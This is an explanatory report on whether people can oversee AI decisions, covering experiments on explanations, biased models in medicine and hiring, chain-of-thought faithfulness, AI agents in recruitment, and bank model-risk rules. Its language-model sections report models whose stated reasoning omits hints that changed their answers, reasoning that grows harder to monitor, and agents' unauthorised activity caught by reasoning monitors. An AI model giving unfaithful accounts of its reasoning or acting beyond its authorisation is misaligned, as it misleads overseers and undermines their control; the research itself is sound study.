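Many early studies reported that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people using it. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI would have improved their results, and they would have done even better by accepting all its advice.

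For their own experiments, they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, meaning its estimate of how likely it was to be right. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as the words that LIME identified as most important to the recommendation. Each group had about 100 people.

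On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89 per cent. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Explanations had no significant benefit on the other two tasks either.

These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanations improved accuracy by about 5 per cent even when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, so people may have learned to rely on it less.

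Suppose a bank's system gets 84 of every 100 loan decisions right and 16 wrong, and that officers normally catch eight of the errors. The bank then adds explanations, which persuade officers to accept two more of the correct outputs and two more of the wrong ones. The number of correct decisions stays the same, but the officers now catch only six of the 16 errors. If the bank measured only overall accuracy, it would conclude that the explanations had made no difference.

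People may also like explanations that do not improve their decisions. In one version of the beer task, an expert wrote the explanations, and participants saw arguments for both answers when the AI was unsure. Seventy per cent of these participants said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

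### Clinicians and a biased model

These participants were mostly members of the public, and their mistakes harmed nobody. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues tested hospital clinicians on a task they do at work. According to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

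Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the standard model and its explanations than without AI. With the biased model, accuracy was 11.3 points lower than without AI, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm.

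The explanations contained the information clinicians needed to reject the biased model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but did not help clinicians recover from the model's errors. This result seriously weakens the idea that professionals will reject a model's bad reasons if they can see them. However, the experiment used written cases, and a doctor at the bedside could have examined the patient or ordered another test.

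*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but the researchers tested only cases where the advice was correct. The study therefore shows that explanations can persuade people to accept good advice, but it doesn't show whether they help people reject bad advice. The review of medical imaging also describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI predictions and to 88.5 per cent with explanations as well, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

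### Professionals in hiring and lending

In an experiment run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions, which the AI Act classes as high-risk work, with recommendations from either a "fair" or a biased AI. The researchers also held interviews and workshops.

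EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, reports that overseers were just as likely to follow the AI's advice whether or not its developers had programmed it for fairness. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. The summary concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

An earlier summary, EU Policy Lab (2024), gives a different impression, reporting that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Both statements can be true if professionals seldom followed either AI and did not distinguish between them. That would be a different failure from automation bias, because officers who ignore every score let through their own errors rather than the system's. With either failure, the bank cannot rely on officers to tell good advice from bad.

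The experiment tested human oversight in general, so it is only indirect evidence about explanations. It also used one set of decisions in two countries, and Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that there are still few studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions.

### When does adding a person improve decisions?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, because the results of a single experiment may depend on an unusual task or a badly designed screen. It compared them using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary within a group. By convention, a value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

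On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Neither showing an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

What mattered more was who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, with a g of minus 0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for several tasks:

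| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, a loan officer's knowledge of lending matters more than his knowledge of the explanation tool. If he could not predict repayment much better than chance, learning to read a SHAP chart would not enable him to identify which scores were wrong.

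In many of the tasks in the analysis, such as judging a review, the person and the AI had the same information. The loan officer, however, can learn about savings that the system has no data on. An experiment that gives both the same file cannot measure the value of that knowledge, so it may understate what staff can contribute. The analysis therefore doesn't show that a bank should remove its officers whenever the system is more accurate on average. The officer's access to other information is a reason to let him override the score when he has a new fact, but a much weaker reason to let him override it because he disagrees with how the system weighs the facts they both have.

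The same researchers later used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, a newer kind of system that produces content such as text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

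Unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. But people can improve this way by accepting more good advice, without catching more errors. The researchers also call these comparisons exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. They excluded simple predictive models, so the finding may not carry over to a conventional credit score. Their own checks of the AI agents' work covered only 30 papers at each stage.

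### What has helped people override errors?

Some changes to how people use a system have worked better than explanations. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs significantly reduced people's acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with ordinary explanations.

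Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most, so a bank that chose its software by staff satisfaction might reject the version that worked best. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thinking. And deciding first takes time. If it added three minutes per file, a loan officer who handles 40 files a day would need two more hours.

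Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found something similar in their third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every apartment's price before they learned about the model. This time, people who could see the model's formula were neither better nor worse at correcting its errors than people who could not. Estimating first seems to have removed the harm from showing the formula.

In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning in red that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They departed further from the model's bad predictions than participants who saw no warning, and showing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Such a warning takes almost no time to read, but the researchers knew when to show it because they had chosen the unusual apartments themselves. A bank would need software to detect unusual applicants, and that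 software could not flag savings missing from its data.

A simpler option than an explanation is to show staff the AI's confidence. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people who saw it did better than either the AI or people working alone. But they also saw the AI's recommendation, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the confidence figure. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing confidence. The figure must also be accurate. Bansal and colleagues had to correct the confidence scores for the review tasks because the model's original ones were a poor guide to its errors.

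The researchers also tried adjusting the explanation to the AI's confidence. When confidence was high, people saw only the case for the AI's answer, and when it was low, they also saw the case for the alternative. This made people less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Doubting a recommendation is not enough if the person cannot work out the right answer. The method also does not help people catch errors the AI makes with high confidence, because they then see only the case for its answer.

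A more radical change is to give the person and the AI different parts of the task. In lending, the officer could check that the applicant's income and savings were complete before the system calculated the score. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments of this kind for their 2024 analysis, and the average gain was not statistically significant. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, even compared with whichever of the person and the AI did better alone. This comparison was exploratory too, but it fits the loan case well, since the officer's advantage is the facts he can find out.

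### Does training work?

Lawmakers and employers have more confidence in training than the evidence supports. None of the experiments described above randomly assigned staff to either a substantial course or no course. Most participants had a few minutes of instructions, and those in the review and logic tasks spent about 13 to 16 minutes on the entire experiment.

Practice with feedback does not reliably teach people to catch wrong decisions. Bansal and colleagues told participants whether they were right after each of 50 beer reviews, and explanations still led them to accept the AI's wrong answers. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine, a publication on EU politics, report another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after using the algorithm and receiving an explanation of how it worked.

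Training on a system's known failures is more promising in principle, because it would tell staff what to look for. Loan officers could practise on past applicants whose savings the system had missed, mixed with applicants it had scored correctly. The warning in the apartment experiment similarly directed people to a particular kind of error. But they saw it while they were deciding, whereas officers would have to remember their training months later. Only an experiment comparing trained and untrained staff could show how much officers remember and whether the training also leads them to override correct scores.

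### Do oversight rules ask for the impossible?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. These policies assume that people can judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and override it when it is wrong. Green reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that people generally cannot do this reliably.

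He also argued that such rules can do harm. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

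Professionals may be better at catching errors than the apartment experiments suggest, but the evidence does not justify assuming that they will catch them. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited from online work platforms tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did, which gives some support to the objection that the experiments mostly tested the wrong people. However, the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participants, and the clinicians misled by the biased model were professionals working in their own field.

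Another reply is that poor design is to blame. The apartment and meal experiments support this, because fairly small changes in what people saw, and when, made them better at resisting errors. If a single warning can help, Green's evidence may reflect the limits of particular screens more than the limits of people. The last reply is that participants had too little training, which is true of most of the experiments but shows only that longer training might work.

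Staff do sometimes catch wrong decisions. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine mention child welfare experts who corrected mistaken algorithmic advice, and Centrelink's staff recognised the error in Robodebt without any explanation tool. In both cases, the staff knew the field well enough to see that the result was wrong. The researchers still call for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight, which is close to Green's demand for evidence.

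Better design and training could therefore answer his first argument in a particular workplace, if the organisation showed that its staff caught errors, but they would not fully answer his second. An agency could still defend rules as harsh as those in the Dutch childcare case by pointing to a capable reviewer.

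## Can staff interpret the decisions of language models and AI agents?

The loan officer's system takes a short list of inputs and returns a number. Many recruiters now use tools built on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Suppose a bank receives 200 applications for an analyst job, and the recruiter has time to interview ten people. A screening tool gives the model each CV with the job description, and the model returns a score out of 100 and a short comment. One candidate comes 41st, with the comment "solid technical skills but limited leadership experience".

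A comment in plain English is another output of the model, so the recruiter can't assume that it describes how the model arrived at the score, even if it looks easier to interpret than a chart of SHAP values.

### What changes with a language model?

SHAP can divide a credit score among a fixed list of inputs, but a CV has no such list. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Italian universities and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes the usual screening process. Software extracts facts from the CV, converts them into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares these with the job description to produce a score. A language model can do several of these steps at once, and anything in the document might affect the result. An attribution tool could still give each word a weight, but knowing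 that "coordinated" added half a point would be of little use to a recruiter.

The output can also vary between runs. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same CV might score 71 in the morning and 76 in the afternoon. If 30 candidates score in that range, their order means very little. The provider can often reduce this randomness, which makes the scores more repeatable but not more accurate.

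The model may also change while the tool looks the same. A provider often builds its tool on a language model that another firm, the model developer, can update. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used pairs of CVs identical except for the candidate's name, and found that racial bias reversed direction between generations of models. A recruiter who had learned to correct for the old model's bias would make the new model's bias worse.

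### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. To test whether this text is faithful, researchers often ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and one would expect a faithful account to mention it.

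In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach of adding cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the cues systematically influenced the models' answers but that the models' explanations never mentioned them.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, as Young reports. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a recruiter shouldn't trust an explanation more because it is detailed.

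Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 exam questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the hints that influenced their answers. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size. Models acknowledged hints that play on their tendency to agree with people in 53.9 per cent of cases. Recruiters give a similar hint when they tell the tool which candidate they prefer.

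Young also searched for keywords showing that a model had noticed the hint. These keywords appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Many tools show staff only the final answer. The exact percentages are uncertain. When Young applied three methods of judging faithfulness to the same 10,276 cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

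One objection is that failing to mention a hint does not make an explanation unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* takes this view, and also warns that a model can mention a hint that had no influence on it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid the problem by measuring whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They calculate how much of the possible improvement it delivers:

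> gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts 70 per cent of answers correctly without the explanation and 76 per cent with it, the gain is 6 out of a possible 30 points, or 20 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, including some about whether an employee would leave their job, the gain was between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than a different model's explanations of the same answers.

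However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The observers in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people, who had to guess how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. GPT-4's explanations improved their guesses, though how much they helped depended heavily on the type of question. The apartment experiments showed that people who can predict a model don't necessarily catch its errors.

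These results may not hold for newer models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models.

### Bias that the reasons don't show

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested stated reasoning on a hiring task. The researchers gave language models CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender and told them not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in a simple set-up, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 per cent. In these tests the bias favoured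 Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

The models' reasoning did not reveal the racial bias. They justified the biased decisions in neutral-sounding terms, similar to "limited leadership experience". A recruiter who read one such comment, or even all 200, could not tell whether race had affected the ranking. A tester could find out by changing the names on the CVs and running them again.

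Mayne and colleagues provide some evidence that models' explanations do not generally conceal the influence of characteristics such as sex, race and age. When their models predicted people's incomes, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when one of these characteristics changed than when it stayed the same. They were more likely to be misleading when education or occupation changed. An explanation can therefore describe a model's main criteria fairly well and still omit a smaller influence that makes the decision unlawful.

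Karvonen and Marks then looked for the bias inside the models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about people from different groups, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with race or gender. While the model processed a CV, they moved its activations to a neutral midpoint along that direction. With this change, the gaps in interview rates were usually below 1 per cent and always below 2.5 per cent. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 4 per cent.

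This tool requires specialists with access to the model's inner workings, and a provider that rents a closed model normally lacks that access. It corrects only for characteristics that someone has thought to look for. A recruiter could benefit from a fairer ranking and understand a statement that men's and women's interview rates now differ by less than 1 per cent. But nobody can yet use the activations to give the recruiter a readable explanation of why this candidate ranked 41st.

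### What would a recruiter need to see?

Punzi and colleagues turned Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and its documentation requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for providers of recruitment tools. One question is what information and interpretability tools enable overseers to interpret the output. Punzi and colleagues explain that recruiters should understand why a candidate received a score so they can detect errors or bias and override the recommendation.

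The evidence they suggest for this question would mostly help specialists. For open models, it includes attribution methods applied to the lists of numbers that represent a CV. Elsewhere in their toolkit, they suggest removing part of a CV to see how the score changes, which is more useful to a recruiter. A provider can do this even with a closed model.

A recruiter also needs to know whether the ranking reflects candidates' qualifications. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 186 job advertisements to create pairs of CVs in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and some extra ones. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96 per cent of pairs, but many other models did worse. When two candidates were equally qualified, models often picked one instead of calling it a tie. Real candidates are harder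 to compare than these pairs because each usually has strengths the other lacks.

These findings suggest what the recruiter's screen, or the documents behind it, should contain:

| What the recruiter wants to know | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the tool read the CV correctly? | The facts it extracted, next to the original document |
| Is the 41st candidate really weaker than the tenth? | Scores from repeated runs, and test results for pairs with a known better candidate |
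| Did limited leadership experience lower her score? | Repeated runs with more leadership experience added and nothing else changed |
| Would she have scored higher with another name? | The provider's tests on CVs that differ only in name or college |
| Is this still the model that the provider tested? | The model's version, and new test results after each update |

None of this relies on the model's account of itself. The comment is still useful, because the recruiter can check it against the CV. If the candidate led a team of 12 for three years, the comment "limited leadership experience" is wrong, whatever produced the score. If he reads the CV and agrees with the comment, it can become his own reason for rejecting her. But he should not tell her that the comment explains her score unless someone has tested whether it does.

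The provider may be unable to supply everything in the table. Punzi and colleagues note that the AI Act requires model developers to give firms that build on their models only fairly general information, and reserves more detailed documentation for the authorities. Trade secrets can restrict access further. Under the Act, the firms are meant to obtain the missing information through written agreements, but the EU's AI Office has not yet published its voluntary model terms. A bank that buys a screening tool may therefore depend on a provider that cannot explain the model either. The toolkit can expose these gaps, though its developers have not yet evaluated it with users in practice.

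### Can anyone oversee an agent as it works?

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as search engines and email, with limited supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs an entire recruitment process. In the bank's case, it might look up all 200 applicants online overnight, email them questions, score their replies, reject 190 and book interviews with the other ten. By morning the recruiter would have a very long record of what the agent did.

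Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, assumes that people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and that it is technically possible to stop or reverse its actions. Agents can work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, especially when several interact. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated what should trigger it. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and the bank, for example, cannot unsend 190 rejections.

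An agent can also fail without any single output being obviously wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. A later version, at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An overseer who checked only whether each message was polite and each order went through might have missed the losses for some time.

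They also criticise the duties of deployers. In their reading, a bank must appoint competent overseers but does not clearly have to set up the oversight measures the provider specifies. This may understate the bank's duty to follow the instructions for use. If those instructions require a person to approve every rejection, a bank that lets the agent send rejections without that approval has probably breached that duty.

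This argument describes the practical problem well, but it doesn't show that Article 14 is unworkable. The article requires the abilities it lists only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it does not expressly require a person to understand every step as it happens. If nobody can effectively oversee a particular recruitment agent, the natural legal conclusion is that the provider may not sell it for that purpose once the duties apply.

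Software could do some of the monitoring by reading the agent's reasoning and alerting a person. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, such monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught its agents' unauthorised activity in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, an AI company. But this works only while the reasoning remains readable and reasonably faithful to how the agent reached its decision. A recruiter would also have to know what an alert meant and how to respond.

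### Reviewing, approving and limiting what agents do

The recruiter could review the agent's records afterwards instead of watching it work. The records can be better evidence than the agent's stated reasons, because they can show which documents it opened and which messages it sent. Review works best when mistakes can be reversed. If he finds the next morning that the agent misread a CV, he can still invite the candidate to interview, unless someone else has already taken the job.

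In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a log of actions, times and permissions cannot show whether a person was able to intervene unless it also records who had the authority to stop the action and how long they had to do so. The log might show that the agent sent a rejection at 3.02 a.m., but not that the recruiter was asleep and had no chance to prevent it. Janssen's argument is a logical one, and he has planned an experiment to test it but not yet reported results. Even a complete record of events would not establish why the model gave a candidate a low score.

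Requiring approval at fixed points prevents some harm. The agent could prepare all its decisions and wait for the recruiter to approve them. But if he sees only the ten proposed interviews, he cannot spot a good candidate among the other 190. If he spends three minutes on each rejection, he needs nine and a half hours, which removes much of the reason for using an agent. If he approves all the rejections in ten minutes, automation bias is likely, and the bank would struggle to show that a person was meaningfully involved in the decisions.

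Limiting what the agent may decide is the most dependable of these measures, because nobody has to follow the agent's reasoning in real time. The bank could let the agent request missing documents and schedule interviews, but not score or reject anyone. The bank should enforce this limit through the agent's access rights as well as its instructions, so that the agent's account cannot send a rejection. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that oversight can undermine the main benefit of agents, their ability to work independently, and strict limits have the same drawback.

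Even a limited agent can influence a decision that it isn't allowed to make. If it summarises each CV for the recruiter and leaves out that a candidate led a team of 12, he may reject the candidate himself for lack of leadership experience. The bank would need to test the summaries for omissions and give him the original CVs and enough time to read those of candidates he plans to reject.

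## What do financial supervisors expect when a model is hard to explain?

Long before banks could buy language models, their supervisors worried that staff would not understand the statistical models banks already used. The Basel Committee's *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001) was a consultation paper on how banks could use their own estimates of borrowers' risk to calculate their capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the FSI quote its statement that a "black box" that is "not well understood by bank personnel" gives no confidence in a bank's ratings or its estimates of default.

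The committee was concerned with bank safety. If a model underestimates how many borrowers will default, the bank holds too little capital and could fail, whereas wrongly refusing an applicant only loses the bank some interest. Rules with this purpose are likely to be better at catching bad loans than unfair refusals.

The definition quoted earlier, that AI is explainable to the extent that bank personnel reasonably understand it, comes from a footnote in the OCC's *Model Risk Management*, a 2021 handbook for US bank examiners. The OCC defined personnel as the managers and staff who carry out or oversee a bank's policies and processes, which is broad enough to include a loan officer. It also told examiners to assess whether banks considered explainability when they rated the risk of their AI models.

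### How do banks divide the work?

The *Backgrounder* from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) defines model risk as the potential for adverse outcomes from the design, development, implementation or use of a model. The definition includes use because a sound model can still do harm if, for example, a loan officer reads a probability of 78 per cent as a rank.

Model risk management is the set of routines by which banks keep this risk under control. Many banks organise it in three "lines of defence", which the OCC's handbook describes. The business units that use models are the first line, independent risk staff are the second, and internal audit is the third. In the loan case, the work might look like this:

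| Who | Usual task | What they could do about savings at other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers (first line) | Use the model and report results that look wrong | Report that many refused applicants have savings elsewhere |
| Model owner, usually a lending manager (first line) | Answer for the model's use and performance | Ask the provider to add other balances to the inputs |
| Validators (second line) | Test the model independently and restrict its use if necessary | Compare repayment by borrowers with and without savings elsewhere |
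| Internal audit (third line) | Check that the other two lines do their work | Check that someone investigated the officers' reports |
| Senior managers and board | Decide how much model risk to accept | Decide whether to keep using the model for these applicants |

The central principle is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, defined in 2011 as critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model on time has little incentive to find faults. A loan officer lacks the competence to criticise the model's mathematics. Centrelink's staff understood what was wrong with Robodebt but lacked the influence to stop it.

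Because the OCC tied competence to technical knowledge and modelling skills, a loan officer could not have provided effective challenge alone. The officer contributes by noticing and reporting odd results. If he doesn't understand the output, the validators will not hear about problems that appear only in conversations with applicants. They may eventually see in the repayment records that too many approved borrowers default, but those records don't include refused applicants, such as one who had savings elsewhere.

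### What do the rules say now?

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and a third agency on 17 April, replaced the 2011 guidance. Effective challenge remains, but now falls to "objective experts" with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about change. Under the old guidance, business areas that used a model were expected to be able to question its assumptions when results made no sense. Now business managers "may raise questions", and users "benefit from" understanding a model's limitations.

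The agencies also gave banks more room to depart from the guidance. They consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticize a bank solely for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, though they still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for them. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so Robodebt's income averaging would probably not count as a model, despite the harm it did.

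On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin to the banks it supervises, rescinded the 2021 handbook, including its definition of explainability, which referred to bank personnel. The new guidance does not replace that definition and mentions "interpretability measures" only as one possible way to check whether a model's design is sound. The agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents, but do not appear to have done so yet.

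Canada is moving in the opposite direction. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 for banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies. According to a law firm's summary, Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025), the guideline covers every model, whatever its purpose and whether built in-house or bought. Firms had asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added some for each stage of a model's life. How much a firm has to do depends on its size, complexity and risk.

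Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that, in the 2023 draft of the guideline, OSFI expected validators to ensure that "relevant stakeholders" could understand a model. If loan officers count as relevant stakeholders, validators would have to consider both whether officers understand the model and whether it predicts accurately. That would be a much stronger requirement than anything in the new US guidance.

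In the UK, the main document is SS1/23, the model risk principles that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, issued for banks in May 2023. The PRA describes explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. It expects banks to understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to the model's users. A bank that kept its validation report in the risk department would not meet this expectation. Sending officers a summary might be enough, even if the bank didn't check whether they understood it.

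The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how UK firms treat their customers, has since published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (October 2026, updated 1 December). The examples come from its supervision of firms, its discussions with industry, and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) has addressed the abilities of human overseers more directly. Its 2026 *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* is for authorities that supervise investment firms rather than lenders, but its four levels of human involvement, which a legal bulletin on Mondaq summarises, also fit the loan case:

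| IOSCO's term | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| Human-in-control | The officer decides, and can use the score or ignore it |
| Human-in-the-loop | The system proposes a refusal, which takes effect only if the officer approves it |
| Human-on-the-loop | The system refuses the applicant unless the officer objects |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The system refuses the applicant without involving the officer |

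IOSCO warns that people overseeing AI may rely on it too much or be unable to oversee parts of it. When an investment firm cites human oversight as a safeguard, supervisors therefore have reason to examine the overseer as well as the procedure. They can check whether the overseer has the necessary abilities and knows the system's design and limitations, and whether anyone is sufficiently accountable for the oversight. IOSCO's summary does not include a test for these abilities.

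### Refusing a model that the bank does not understand

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that these rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Banks have to apply the strictest checks to their riskiest models, and complexity is one of the things that make a model risky. A bank that cannot explain a model well enough can reject it, accept it with other safeguards, or choose a simpler one.

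Under the rules of the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose if it does not fully understand the model. US and Japanese supervisors have been more flexible. Under the 2011 US guidance, a bank that lacked full information about a supplier's model could rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output responds) and on comparisons with other models. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that a bank may have to validate a model using the best information available.

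The UAE's rule gives banks more power over their suppliers, because a provider that calls its model confidential will lose the sale. Providers therefore have a reason to explain what 78 means and what the system leaves out. The rule also prevents a bank from buying a system and then finding out that nobody can answer an applicant's questions.

"Fully" is a very demanding standard, since nobody fully understands a large language model, including the firm that developed it. Judging by the British survey mentioned earlier, a strict version of the rule would remove many systems from use, and some of these may be better than their replacements. The rule also requires the bank to understand the model, so one expert validator might be enough to comply, even if every loan officer still misread the score.

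### Choosing a model that people can follow

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of black boxes with post hoc explanations. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box in every case would be equivalent to the model, making the black box unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the reader can't tell which.

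Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. She accepts that the best model for some tasks may be complex, but finds that simpler models often do about as well on well-organised data with meaningful variables, such as income and account balance. In her best-known example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. But COMPAS was not very accurate, so this comparison does not show that short lists of rules can match the best complex models.

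Other evidence on accuracy is mixed. In the pneumonia study discussed earlier, the transparent model was less accurate than the neural network. The European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, has said that complex models may perform better. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, argue that complex models don't necessarily predict more accurately than interpretable ones. They also cite Spanish researchers who propose restricting a credit model's internal logic during training to improve both its predictions and its interpretability.

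A bank can build an interpretable model and a complex one and compare them on its own data, without settling whether complex models are more accurate in general. If the interpretable model gets 83 per cent of decisions right and the complex one gets 84 per cent, the complex model makes 100 fewer mistakes over 10,000 applications. The bank would have to decide whether those 100 better decisions are worth more than exact reasons for all 10,000 applicants. If the complex model made only two fewer mistakes, it would be hard to justify.

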